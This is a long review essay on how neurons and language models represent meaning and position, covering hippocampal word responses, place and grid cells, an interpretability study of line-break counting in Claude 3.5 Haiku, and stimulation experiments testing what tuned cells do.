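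A match that appears only with contextual embeddings could arise even if the neurons do not encode word meaning. Suppose a story reaches a hospital, and the words "nurse", "window" and "coat" follow within a few seconds. BERT's vectors for the three words are similar partly because they reflect the same surrounding words. If the neurons' firing changes slowly, their responses to the three words will also be similar, whatever the words mean. Word2Vec would not show this effect, because its vector for "window" does not depend on the surrounding words. But this would not explain why the relation with Word2Vec was reversed rather than absent.

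In *Open reviews* (2026), Samuel Nastase raised a similar worry about a companion preprint from the Baylor laboratory, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, which describes the response to a word as a weighted sum of the responses to that word and the words around it. Nastase generally believed the results but recommended two stricter checks. The first is to shuffle the words in whole blocks, because shuffling them one by one destroys the resemblance between neighbours and makes the real data look better by comparison. The second is to test each model on continuous stretches of speech, or whole stories, that it was not fitted to.

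### Cells that respond to unrelated nouns

*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), a preprint the laboratory released in May 2026, argues that hippocampal cells are polysemantic. The team recorded 498 neurons while fifteen patients listened to six podcasts from *The Moth Radio Hour*, totaling 7,346 words over 47 minutes.

The team analysed only the nouns. They took each noun's embedding from layer 36 of GPT-2 and reduced it to its coordinates along the 100 directions in which the embeddings varied most. For each neuron, they then fitted a regression that predicted its firing from these 100 numbers, with a penalty on large weights.

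As in the earlier study, distances between population responses followed distances between embeddings, and the match improved as the team included more neurons. They repeated the analysis on simulated concept cells, which responded to between 0.2% and 1% of words, the range Waydo and colleagues had estimated. These cells showed almost no match with GPT-2 at any level.

This comparison rules out less than it seems to. If each of 498 cells responded to a random 0.5% of words, a typical word would activate two or three cells, and only about one pair of words in 80 would share an active cell. Nearly all words would then be about equally far apart, so there would be no pattern of distances to match. But cells in the medial temporal lobe don't respond to random sets of items. Reber and colleagues found that the population responds similarly to pictures from the same category, although many of the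 cells looked like concept cells.

The team looked for groups of words that drive the same cells, using a method that breaks the population's activity into modules, each a different weighting of all the neurons. The method found thirteen modules. The team then measured how far apart each module's highest-scoring words were in fastText, a word embedding that does not depend on context.

| Top words of the module, compared with random words | Modules |
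|---|---|
| Closer together in meaning | 1 |
| No different from chance | 8 |
| Further apart in meaning | 4 |

Most of the modules were random mixtures, but Yan and Hayden emphasize the four scattered ones because chance alone would rarely produce so many. The scatter may also be the same effect as the earlier reversal, measured another way. If words that are similar in a context-free embedding produce more different responses, the words that drive the same cells will tend to be further apart in that embedding.

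The cells also responded to many words. Their lifetime sparseness averaged 0.37, on a scale from near 0 for a cell that responds equally to all words to near 1 for a cell that responds to only one. By the usual formula, a cell that fired equally for 63% of words and not at all for the rest would score 0.37, while one that fired for 0.5% of words would score 0.995. The standard deviation was 0.31, so the cells ranged from barely selective to quite selective.

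### Predicted responses to 50,000 nouns

A 47-minute recording contains only a small part of a person's vocabulary. The team therefore used each neuron's 100 weights to predict its response to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients had not heard in the recording. On a two-dimensional map that places similar nouns close together, the predicted responses had several separate peaks. For more neurons than expected by chance, the nouns with the highest predicted responses were further apart in meaning than randomly chosen nouns. This held for any number of top nouns from 10 to 100.

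Yan and Hayden recognized that their method might favour this result, because its penalty spreads weight over many dimensions instead of choosing a few. As a control, they decomposed the embeddings differently and used a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, and the results did not change.

The control does not address the fact that both versions predict a neuron's response from a single weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. This treats every neuron as an axis cell, like the face cells that Chang and Tsao described. An axis cell that fires only for the 7% of nouns furthest along its axis responds to 3,500 of the 50,000, and these can be scattered over many parts of the map and look like separate peaks.

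Even the extra distance between a cell's preferred nouns could come from the method. A weighted sum tends to be highest for nouns with unusual embeddings, and unusual nouns can be further from each other than typical ones. Comparing a cell's preferred nouns with those that score highest under random weights, rather than with random nouns, would test this. The 50,000 responses are predictions of the fitted model, and only new recordings could confirm them.

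### From polysemantic cells to superposition

Yan and Hayden take polysemantic cells as support for superposition. They argue that language is well suited to superposition because there are many concepts and only a few come up at any moment, the same sparsity that the small networks of Elhage and colleagues relied on.

The conclusion needs more evidence, because superposition depends on the number of features compared with the number of neurons. The regression described each noun with 100 numbers, and the team recorded 498 neurons, so the model that accounted for the data had about five neurons per dimension. The team chose the figure of 100, so this ratio does not show that the hippocampus has more neurons than features, but the analysis could not have detected the reverse. Evidence for superposition would have to show more separate features than neurons, for example by recovering the features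 with a sparse autoencoder and then checking them on new words.

Several other things can make a cell respond to apparently unrelated words:

- The words may be related for the patient. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an airplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* An embedding trained on text would probably put the two some distance apart.
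- The cell may respond to sound. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, report that hippocampal neurons follow acoustic features of speech as well as meaning. Words that sound alike often have nothing else in common.
- The "cell" may be two cells. If the electrode picks up two neurons with similar spikes and the experimenters count them as one, it will seem to respond to both neurons' words. The Baylor team sorted the spikes by hand and had a second person check them, which reduces this risk.

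Learned associations could also make superposition look more common than it is, while sound and sorting errors are unrelated to it.

### The same words in another story

The team also tested whether neurons kept their tuning from one story to the next by fitting the weights separately to random halves of each story. In all fifteen patients, the weights were more similar between two halves of the same story than between halves of different stories. Slow changes in the recording do not seem to explain this, because the weights did not differ more between stories that were further apart in time.

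The geometry was more stable than the single cells. For each of the fifteen pairs of stories, the team took the nouns that occurred in both and compared the tables of distances. The average correlation was 0.21, compared with zero for mismatched words. This is clearly above chance, but the distances in one story account for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Noise probably lowered the correlation, since most nouns occur only a few times in a story. The same correlation between two halves of one story would show how high it could have been.

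To study the effect of the preceding words, the team compared three models of each neuron. The first used only the noun. The second also let the context raise or lower the firing rate. The third let the context change which nouns drove the neuron as well, an effect called nonlinear mixed selectivity. The third model performed best for nearly every length of context, and about a quarter of the neurons showed significant tuning only in that model.

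A related test is less convincing. For nouns that occurred at least five times, the team found that the more the contexts differed, the more the responses differed, which they interpret as the hippocampus keeping similar memories apart. But they defined context as the population's average activity during up to 20 preceding words. If firing changes slowly, activity just before a word will resemble activity during it, and the same result will appear whatever the words mean. Comparing with randomly chosen contexts does not remove this effect, because it also breaks the link in time.

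### Where concept cells fit in

Yan and Hayden do not think their results refute concept cells. They propose a continuum in which isolated pictures of familiar things favour dedicated cells, while continuous speech, which conveys thousands of concepts in quick succession, favours polysemantic ones. Researchers also disagree about whether concept cells respond in an all-or-none way or by degrees, as *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* explains.

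The difference in stimuli alone may explain the different results. The podcasts were stories told by strangers, so during the 47 minutes a concept cell for the patient's sister would have received only weak and irregular input from other words.

Evidence on context conflicts more directly. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* compared responses to the same person or place in two stories. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories while patients were learning them, and all did during recall. Fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a particular person in a particular story. A decoder that used all the neurons could identify the person but not the story. Bausch and colleagues likewise found few cells that responded to specific combinations of picture and question.

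Both findings could be correct, because a person stays the same from one story to another, while a noun's meaning can change with the words before it. The methods also differ. A cell's strong response to one person is clear after a few trials, whereas the Baylor models combine weak effects over thousands of words, and weak effects are easier to confuse with slow changes in firing.

### English and Spanish in the same cells

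Changing the language is a harder test of the geometry because it changes the sound of nearly every word but not the meaning. In a study published in *Cell* in 2026, the Baylor team recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four patients who had learned both English and Spanish by the age of about five. As *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes, the patients listened to matched stories and podcasts for about two hours in each language, read short matched phrases aloud, and talked with native speakers of both languages.

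Only a few neurons in every hundred, called "cross-language neurons", responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most neurons had largely different tuning in the two languages. But the distances between words were similar, so if "cat" and "dog" produced similar responses, "gato" and "perro" usually did too. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this match remained when the team left out the cross-language neurons.

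A rotation in activity space can produce this combination. In the following example, the Spanish responses of two neurons are their English responses rotated by 90 degrees about the point (20, 20).

| Word | Neuron 1, English | Neuron 2, English | Neuron 1, Spanish | Neuron 2, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog / perro | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Cat / gato | 28 | 26 | 14 | 28 |
| Galaxy / galaxia | 10 | 16 | 24 | 10 |

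Neuron 1 fires most for "dog" in English but most for "galaxia" in Spanish. The firing patterns for dog and cat are 6.3 apart in both languages, and each is more than 20 from the pattern for galaxy. The recordings also resembled this example in that nearly the same neurons took part in both languages, and to nearly the same degree.

Yan suggests that the rotation keeps the languages from interfering with each other, since each has its own readout directions. But it also means that a readout that works for one language can fail for another. In the example, a readout that counts a word as an animal when neuron 1 fires above 19 spikes per second is right for all three English words, but in Spanish it misses "gato" and counts "galaxia" as an animal. A brain area that receives these signals would need separate weights for each language, or some other signal about which language is in use. The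 shared distances therefore do not by themselves explain how a person translates a word.

Matching distances also do not show that the brain has a single store of meanings. Two separate stores, one for each language, would have matching distances too if each gave similar responses to words with similar meanings. The team found matching distances between the patients' neurons and mBERT, a language model trained on many languages, even though the two systems share no cells. The evidence that the same neurons respond to both languages favours a common store, but the same cells could also hold two independent codes.

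If the English and Spanish stories tell the same events in the same order, words that occur close together in one will occur close together in the other, and slow changes in firing could also make the two tables of distances more alike. The phrases and free conversations are useful here because they do not follow a story. mBERT also has a shared geometry with different readout directions for the two languages, according to *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint of the study. Yan notes that the model relies more than the brain on how words look, such as the letters that "universe" and "universo" share. The four patients spoke two related languages, and the team wants to test less similar ones, such as English and Mandarin.

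### Neurons during speech

Cells in the cortex can look more orderly than those in the hippocampus. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, researchers used 300-dimensional embeddings to sort the words patients heard into nine domains of meaning, such as actions and states. Some prefrontal neurons responded more strongly to words from particular domains, and this selectivity was weaker when the words came as a scrambled list.

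Several of the same researchers then studied speech. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, recorded neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex of eight patients during unscripted conversations. The patients spoke 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences, and the team recorded 579 neurons, according to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*. Software labelled each word with its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, and its depth, which is the number of nested phrases that contain it. The team then tested which labels predicted a neuron's firing before the patient said the word.

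| Firing depended on | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Depth of the word in the sentence | About 16% |
| Relation to other words, such as subject or object | About 10% |
| Part of speech | About 9% |
| Both grammar and meaning | About 2% |

Cai and colleagues concluded that different neurons specialize in different aspects of language, while the population as a whole captures both the grammar and the meaning of a word. In *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain*, Sares takes the result as support for the idea that single neurons can code some high-level features of language without a pattern across many cells.

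Little overlap is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems, because few neurons passed any one test. If tuning to part of speech and tuning to depth were unrelated, about 1.4% of the neurons (9% of 16%), or about eight cells, would have both. Specialization would produce fewer than that. But noise could also keep the overlap small if every neuron followed both properties weakly, because each test would detect only some of the neurons and few would happen to pass both.

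The neurons' firing also depended on up to five preceding words, nearly a whole sentence, since the patients' sentences averaged 5.5 words. The signal about a word was strongest about a second before the patient said it. At an ordinary rate of two or three words per second, the patient was then still saying earlier words, which limit what can come next. For example, "the" usually comes shortly before a noun, so a neuron that responded to "the" could appear to predict nouns.

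As a control, the team replaced the real sentences with randomly chosen ones or with meaningless words, and the models could no longer predict the firing. This shows that the link depends on what the patient was saying, but it does not establish whether a neuron follows the planned word or the ones before it. The signals were also stronger in the left half of the brain, which dominates language in most people. Neurons with different preferences were mixed together within a small area, and the combined electrical activity at an electrode often reflected a different property from the one the neuron there responded to.

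Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue instead that each neuron can respond to several levels of language at once. They point out that grammar and meaning are hard to separate. English speakers say "drove them crazy" or "drove them bananas" but not "drove them sad", although "made them sad" is fine. A language model learns such patterns in the same way as regular grammar, without separate units for rules and meanings. If the brain does the same, the share of neurons found to be tuned to both grammar and meaning, currently 2%, should grow with longer recordings, as weaker effects become detectable. If the neurons specialize, the overlap should stay below the level expected by chance even in longer recordings.

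## Position in space and in a line of text

The hippocampus responds to words, but it is better known for cells that track an animal's location. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings and hardly at all elsewhere. Researchers call them place cells, and the area where each cell fires is its place field. A place field is a tuning curve for position, and the overlapping fields of many cells cover the whole floor.

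### Reading a rat's position

Wilson and McNaughton (1993), in *Dynamics of the hippocampal ensemble code for space*, tested whether the firing of a group of hippocampal cells specifies where a rat is. They recorded 73 to 148 neurons at once in each of three rats as it searched for chocolate pellets in a familiar box about 60 centimetres square. They calculated each cell's average firing rate at every location. Then, for each second of the recording, they found the location whose average rates best matched the rates recorded in that second.

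After subtracting 5 centimetres for the inaccuracy of the tracking system, they estimated the average error at about 5 centimetres for two rats and 2 for the third, which had the most recorded cells. This subtracts too much if the tracking and decoding errors are independent, because then their squares add, and the decoding errors come to nearly 9 and 5 centimetres. The decoder's average firing rates also came from the same minutes that it decoded, which may have made the error look smaller. Even so, a few dozen active cells were enough to locate the rat to within a small part of the box.

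By extrapolation, an error of 1 centimetre would require about 130 cells with a one-second window and about 380 with a window of a tenth of a second. Windows longer than a second did not reduce the error, because the rat was moving.

In the familiar box, only 34 of 76, 24 of 71 and 40 of 141 pyramidal cells (the main cell type in the hippocampus) had a place field, and the rest were almost silent. When the experimenters removed a partition and let the rats into a new area, many of the silent cells began to fire there. The new fields were unstable at first and the decoder did worse, but the decoder improved within about 20 minutes. The fields in the familiar box stayed much the same.

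### Why the path bends

Place cells represent position along a curved path in activity space. For example, three cells might have bell-shaped fields on a one-metre track, each with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres and a peak rate of 20 spikes per second.

| Rat's position | Cell centred at 20 cm | Cell centred at 50 cm | Cell centred at 80 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 20 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 2.7 | 20 | 2.7 |
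| 80 cm | 0 | 2.7 | 20 |

The point for 50 centimetres lies at (2.7, 20, 2.7) because the path bends toward the middle cell's axis. If the path were straight, the point would lie halfway between the other two points, at (10, 2.7, 10). On a longer track, each additional field would bend the path toward another axis.

The bending also changes the distances between responses. The responses at 20 and 50 centimetres are 24.6 apart, and those at 20 and 80 centimetres are only slightly further apart, at 28.3. Once two places share no active cells, moving them further apart doesn't change the distance between their responses. With ramp-shaped tuning that never levels off, the path would be straight and the distances would keep growing.

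De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how many axes such a path needs. For cells with identical bell-shaped fields evenly spaced round a circular track, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 0.44/σ axes, where σ is the width of the fields as a fraction of the track's length. That is four or five axes if σ is a tenth of the track and 44 if it is a hundredth, although one number specifies the position. For cells tuned to several variables at once, the number of axes grows exponentially with the number of variables. The number of axes is therefore a poor guide to how many variables a population represents. Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* that real place fields vary in size and most are small, so the path for real place cells should bend a great deal.

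Neurons can also be tuned to a variable that an experimenter can't measure. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, recorded from two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. Some neurons fired faster and faster as the monkey decided, while the firing rates of many others rose and fell in seemingly unrelated ways. A model with one hidden variable, the state of the decision, and a separate tuning curve for each neuron explained nearly all the variation in single neurons' firing rates that any model could explain.

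### Grid cells

The entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus, contains grid cells, each of which fires at many places. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005) reported that in rats these places form a regular grid of equilateral triangles across the floor. The grids of neighbouring cells have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. The pattern persists when landmarks are gone, so the cells probably use the animal's own movements to keep track of its position.

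Grid cells with the same spacing and orientation form a module. A module's activity is the same at places one grid spacing apart, so one module is not enough to distinguish them. Two modules with different spacings can distinguish places over a much longer range. If their spacings along one direction are 60 and 85 centimetres, their combined activity repeats exactly only after 10.2 metres. But it nearly repeats after about 4.2 metres, where seven of the shorter spacings almost equal five of the longer ones, so noise reduces the usable range.

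The repetition also determines the shape of a module's activity. If a rat walks one grid spacing in either of two directions along the grid, the activity returns to its starting pattern. The points for all positions therefore form a sheet with its opposite edges joined, a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested whether the activity of grid cells forms a torus, using six modules from three rats, with 66 to 189 grid cells in each. They first reduced the activity to six dimensions. Six dimensions suit grid cells because *Hexagons all the way down* describes an ideal grid cell's firing as the sum of three waves across the floor, and each wave needs two coordinates. They then placed a ball around each data point, enlarged the balls together and recorded which holes appeared and for how long.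 A torus has one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had this pattern, and the holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and most cells kept their positions on it. It persisted in five modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In the box, the firing of cells in five of the six modules depended more closely on the population's position on the torus than on the rat's position on the floor. The remaining module had few cells. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, the torus appeared even in head-fixed mice that could only run forward or backward on a wheel.

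### Counting characters in a line

A language model also has to track a position when it writes text with lines of limited width, as in old emails and source code. To predict a line break, it needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word, but its input tokens do not come with their lengths.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model several generations behind Anthropic's current ones, predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of each text, the model predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability.

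A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, yielded ten features whose activity depended on the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two features were active together for most counts. The ranges got wider further along the line. Place cells on a track would show a similar pattern.

The team then averaged an early layer's activity for each count from 1 to 150. Six axes accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages, and the 150 points formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix along the first three axes. The ten features alone closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks where it passed near a feature's direction.

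A linear readout predicted the count from this activity with an R² of 0.985. A linear readout can recover a position even from a curved path, so this fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. For example, a sum of place cells' firing rates, each weighted by the centre of the cell's field, approximately gives a rat's position on a track.

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. To keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, the activity for 150 would have to be far larger than the activity for 1. The network also rescales its activity between steps, which would squeeze the large counts together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

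A curve that winds through a few dimensions avoids both problems. If 150 counts are evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1, with 150 next to 1 for simplicity, neighbours are 0.042 apart. If the curve also goes five times round a second circle of the same size while it goes once round the first, and each point is scaled back to distance 1 from the origin, neighbours are 0.15 apart. Counts 30 apart have the same position on the second circle but different positions on the first, just as two places that produce the same activity in one grid module can produce different activity in another.

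The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In this example, the overlap between two counts is slightly negative when they are 15 apart and rises again to 0.65 when they are 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found weaker ripples of this kind in the model.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare the count with the line width. Line-break tokens encode, in a second curved representation, the width of the line they end. A head multiplies the activity at the current token by one matrix and the activity at each earlier token by another, and takes more information from tokens where the two results overlap strongly.

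The team found heads whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the overlap is greatest when the character count is a little below the line width. The circle example shows why this takes more than one dimension. Each character corresponds to 2.4 degrees, so the head moves the count forward by 10 characters by rotating it 24 degrees.

| Count | Line width | Product of the two numbers | Overlap after the turn |
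|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | −0.98 |
| 90 | 100 | 9,000 | 1.00 |

If the model stored the character count and the line width along straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and a product of 2,000 could mean 10 characters left (40 of 50) or 80 (20 of 100). After the rotation, the overlap is greatest when 10 characters are left, whatever the line width.

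One head is not enough, because its output was similar for 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the required range. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. A readout of this kind scored a true line break higher than another token 91% of the time.

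### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by removing the directions that held the count in one early layer of the model. The model's predictions got much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers compared this with removing the same number of random directions.

They also changed the model's represented character count directly. One prompt ended 42 characters into a line, where the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The team subtracted the average activity for 42 characters and added the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed activity only within the six dimensions of the curve. This is good evidence that the curve matters, though this finer test used a single prompt.

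In the last test, they changed only the text. Some attention heads that count characters attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they also attend to the symbol "@@", where the count may need to restart. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 character pairs tested, most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly came from code.

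Other models have similar curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to the character count in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and the helix accounted for 69% of the variance. Training the model to break lines raised this only to 73%. Training it to match the helix raised the figure to 93%, which shows that the model can learn the shape, but not that it needs the helix.

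### Numbers and weekdays

Language models represent numbers in a way that resembles grid modules even more closely. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark that three language models place whole numbers on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Changing the models' activity along this helix changed how they added and subtracted. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. The number 37 lies seven-tenths of the way round this circle, and adding 25 moves it half a turn to two-tenths, the position of 62.

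Weekdays show that it is easy to read too much into such shapes. The average activities for the seven days lie on a ring in calendar order, and earlier researchers had suggested that the arcs between them might represent the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three open models in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved the activity around the ring in equal steps in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it had moved the activity close to the output, where little computation remains to sharpen the differences.

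Prompts that gave a time of day moved the activity round the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the team moved the activity halfway to the next day, the train time that the model predicted changed by about a minute at most. A move of equal size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day moved the activity toward the centre of the ring rather than into the arcs between days.

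Weekdays are discrete, so a true continuum was unlikely, and part of the step pattern came from the model's output for the names of the days. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a model's answers change smoothly as one moves along its curves for colour and temperature. Both results may be right, since colour and temperature can take intermediate values.

A model's representations can also form curves that the model doesn't use. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the circles for months and the open curves for historical years to statistics of which words occur together. A ring of months may therefore show only that neighbouring months appear in similar texts. There is stronger evidence that the model uses its representation of the character count, because changing it changed the line breaks.

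### How far the likeness goes

Place cells and the ten features both have broad, overlapping tuning to one variable, and in both cases a decoder can find the position from the few that are active. Unlike place cells, the model has no spiking noise, and its count is off by about 5 characters on average because the estimate itself is imperfect. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count roughly from the number of tokens and their typical length, with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads in the first two layers together reach 0.97.

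The features are also directions in activity space, not cells. A sparse autoencoder's penalty on total activity favours covering a curve with a few directions, each active over one stretch, so the hill-shaped tuning comes partly from the method. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges with dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the ranges don't depend much on the number of features, but all of these dictionaries favoured sparse activity. Place cells show hill-shaped tuning in their recorded spikes, without any such decomposition.

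The model's six-dimensional curve may resemble grid cells more than place cells. Narrow place fields spread the path over many axes, while the model fits 150 counts into six, which makes its curve ripple. A sum of waves with different periods describes this curve almost as well as the best six axes do. But each grid module's firing pattern repeats many times across a large room, and the model's curve does not return to its starting point.

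### Many features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but the features were better for finding it. The team had first tried fitting readouts to guessed quantities, without knowing that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only at line breaks. Features did not make the discovery automatic, though. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found hill-shaped position features again, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

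The curve gives the simpler explanation, because one rotation replaces a long list of interactions between the features for the count and the features for the width. It also led to a correct prediction. After finding one head that turns the curve, the team expected others with different offsets and found them.

A curve is a good description only if the points between the measured ones occur in practice and have intermediate effects. The weekday ring meets neither condition, so seven separate states describe it better. The character count has no large gaps, because every whole number up to the line width occurs in ordinary text.

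In the brain, the evidence for a single shape is stronger for grid cells than for place cells. Grid-cell activity keeps its torus shape from one environment to another and, in most modules, during sleep, when the cells have no movement across the floor to track. A largely different set of place cells is active in each new area, so the path for one room runs along different axes from the path for the next.

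## What a neuron's tuning shows about its function

Place cells, face cells and concept cells are named for what makes them fire. Researchers usually conclude that a face cell's function is to represent faces because it responds more to faces than to anything else in the experiment, and because a decoder can detect from its spikes whether a face is present. But the cell's function depends on what the rest of the brain does with those spikes, which a tuning curve doesn't measure. In The Transmitter, Stefano Fusi warned colleagues not to "reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons."

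### What the experiment left out

The label given to a neuron depends on what the experimenter tested. Waydo and colleagues estimated that a concept cell that responds to one of 100 pictures probably responds to dozens of other things the patient knows. A face cell's tuning also changes about a tenth of a second into its response.

A subtler error arises when the experimenter never varies something a neuron is tuned to. Most MT cells are tuned to depth as well as to direction of motion. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used the image of a rotating cylinder made of two transparent sheets of dots, one moving left and the other right. Small differences between the images in the two eyes determine which sheet appears in front, and so which way the cylinder seems to turn. A cell that prefers rightward motion in front favours one of the two rotations, although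 the label "rightward" would suggest that it cannot tell them apart, since both contain rightward motion. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments, stimulating such cells biased the monkeys' reports toward the rotation that matched the cells' preferred combination of direction and depth.

### Information that nothing uses

A decoder can also find information that the brain ignores. Cicmil and Krug give the example of a pair of images, one for each eye, in which every light dot in one image is dark in the other. Cells in visual cortex still respond according to the depth that the dots' positions imply, so a decoder could recover that depth, but viewers see no coherent depth.

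A neuron's contribution depends on how much weight downstream neurons give its spikes, and its tuning does not determine this weight. Even an ideal decoder for detecting small differences in a stimulus gives no weight to a neuron at the peak of its tuning curve. Real downstream neurons may leave out informative neurons because they have no connections from them.

Researchers often compare trials with identical stimuli to see whether a cell's firing is related to the animal's decisions. Choice probability is the chance that the cell fired more on a trial when the animal chose the cell's preferred direction than on a trial when it chose the opposite direction. A value of 0.5 means the firing has no relation to the choice.

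However, a cell can have a higher value without influencing anything. Suppose the animal's choice depends on whether some noisy quantity in its brain is positive, and the cell's own noise has a correlation ρ with that quantity. If all the noise follows a bell curve, the choice probability is

½ + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2).

Zohary and colleagues found an average noise correlation of 0.12 between neighbouring MT cells. If one MT cell alone determined an animal's choice, a neighbour with this correlation would have a choice probability of 0.55, even if the neighbour's spikes reached no other cell. Signals that return to sensory areas after the animal has decided can also raise a cell's choice probability. Experimenters therefore have to change a cell's activity to find out whether it affects the choice.

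### Stimulating motion and face cells

MT suits this test because its cells form columns that share a preferred direction, so a weak current through an electrode mostly drives cells that prefer the same direction. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used the moving-dots task from Britten's comparison of cells and monkeys, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two lamps. On a random half of the trials, a 10-microampere current ran for as long as the dots were visible.

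Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, report that the current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted them toward the preferred direction of the stimulated cells. The effect was as large as having another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction at one site, and another 20.1% at a second site. For comparison, a monkey in one recording session needed only 6.1% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time. Stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, which had opposite preferred directions, pushed the choices in opposite directions. The current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover.

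This is strong evidence that the monkeys used the direction signals in MT, but it concerns clusters of cells rather than individual ones. About half the sites showed no significant effect, even though the experimenters had chosen sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres.

Depth tuning may account for some of the difference between sites. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* repeated the experiment at 102 sites in three monkeys after measuring how strongly the cells at each site were tuned to depth. In two of the monkeys, stimulating sites without depth tuning strongly biased judgements of direction, while stimulating depth-tuned sites had little or no effect, even though the task did not involve depth. Two cells with the same tuning curve for direction can therefore differ greatly in how much they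 influence judgements of direction.

There is similar causal evidence that face cells contribute to face perception. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) had monkeys judge whether noisy images showed faces. Stimulating face-selective sites biased the monkeys toward answering "face", and the effect was larger at more selective sites. Stimulating other sites did not bias them this way. Silencing the middle face patch has also made monkeys worse at detecting faces, but not bodies or other objects.

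The label "face cell" is still too narrow. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* found that stimulation strongly distorted monkeys' perception of faces and left their perception of many objects unchanged, but it altered how they saw apples, cartoon houses and even some objects that did not activate the patch. The effect on apples fits Vinken and colleagues' finding that face cells give graded responses to other objects. The effect on objects that did not activate the patch is harder to explain from tuning, though current in one patch can also drive cells elsewhere through their connections.

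*It is not just the category* reports a more complicated result for a patch that responds to bodies. Stimulating the patch changed judgements of inanimate objects as well as bodies, instead of simply producing more "body" answers, and the effect also depended on where on the screen the monkey had to look to answer.

### Silencing cells that follow a decision

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the monkey's parietal cortex, contains cells that seem to track a decision as it forms. When a monkey judges moving dots and answers by looking at a target, these cells' firing rises or falls faster when the motion is stronger. Many researchers took this to mean that LIP adds up the evidence from MT.

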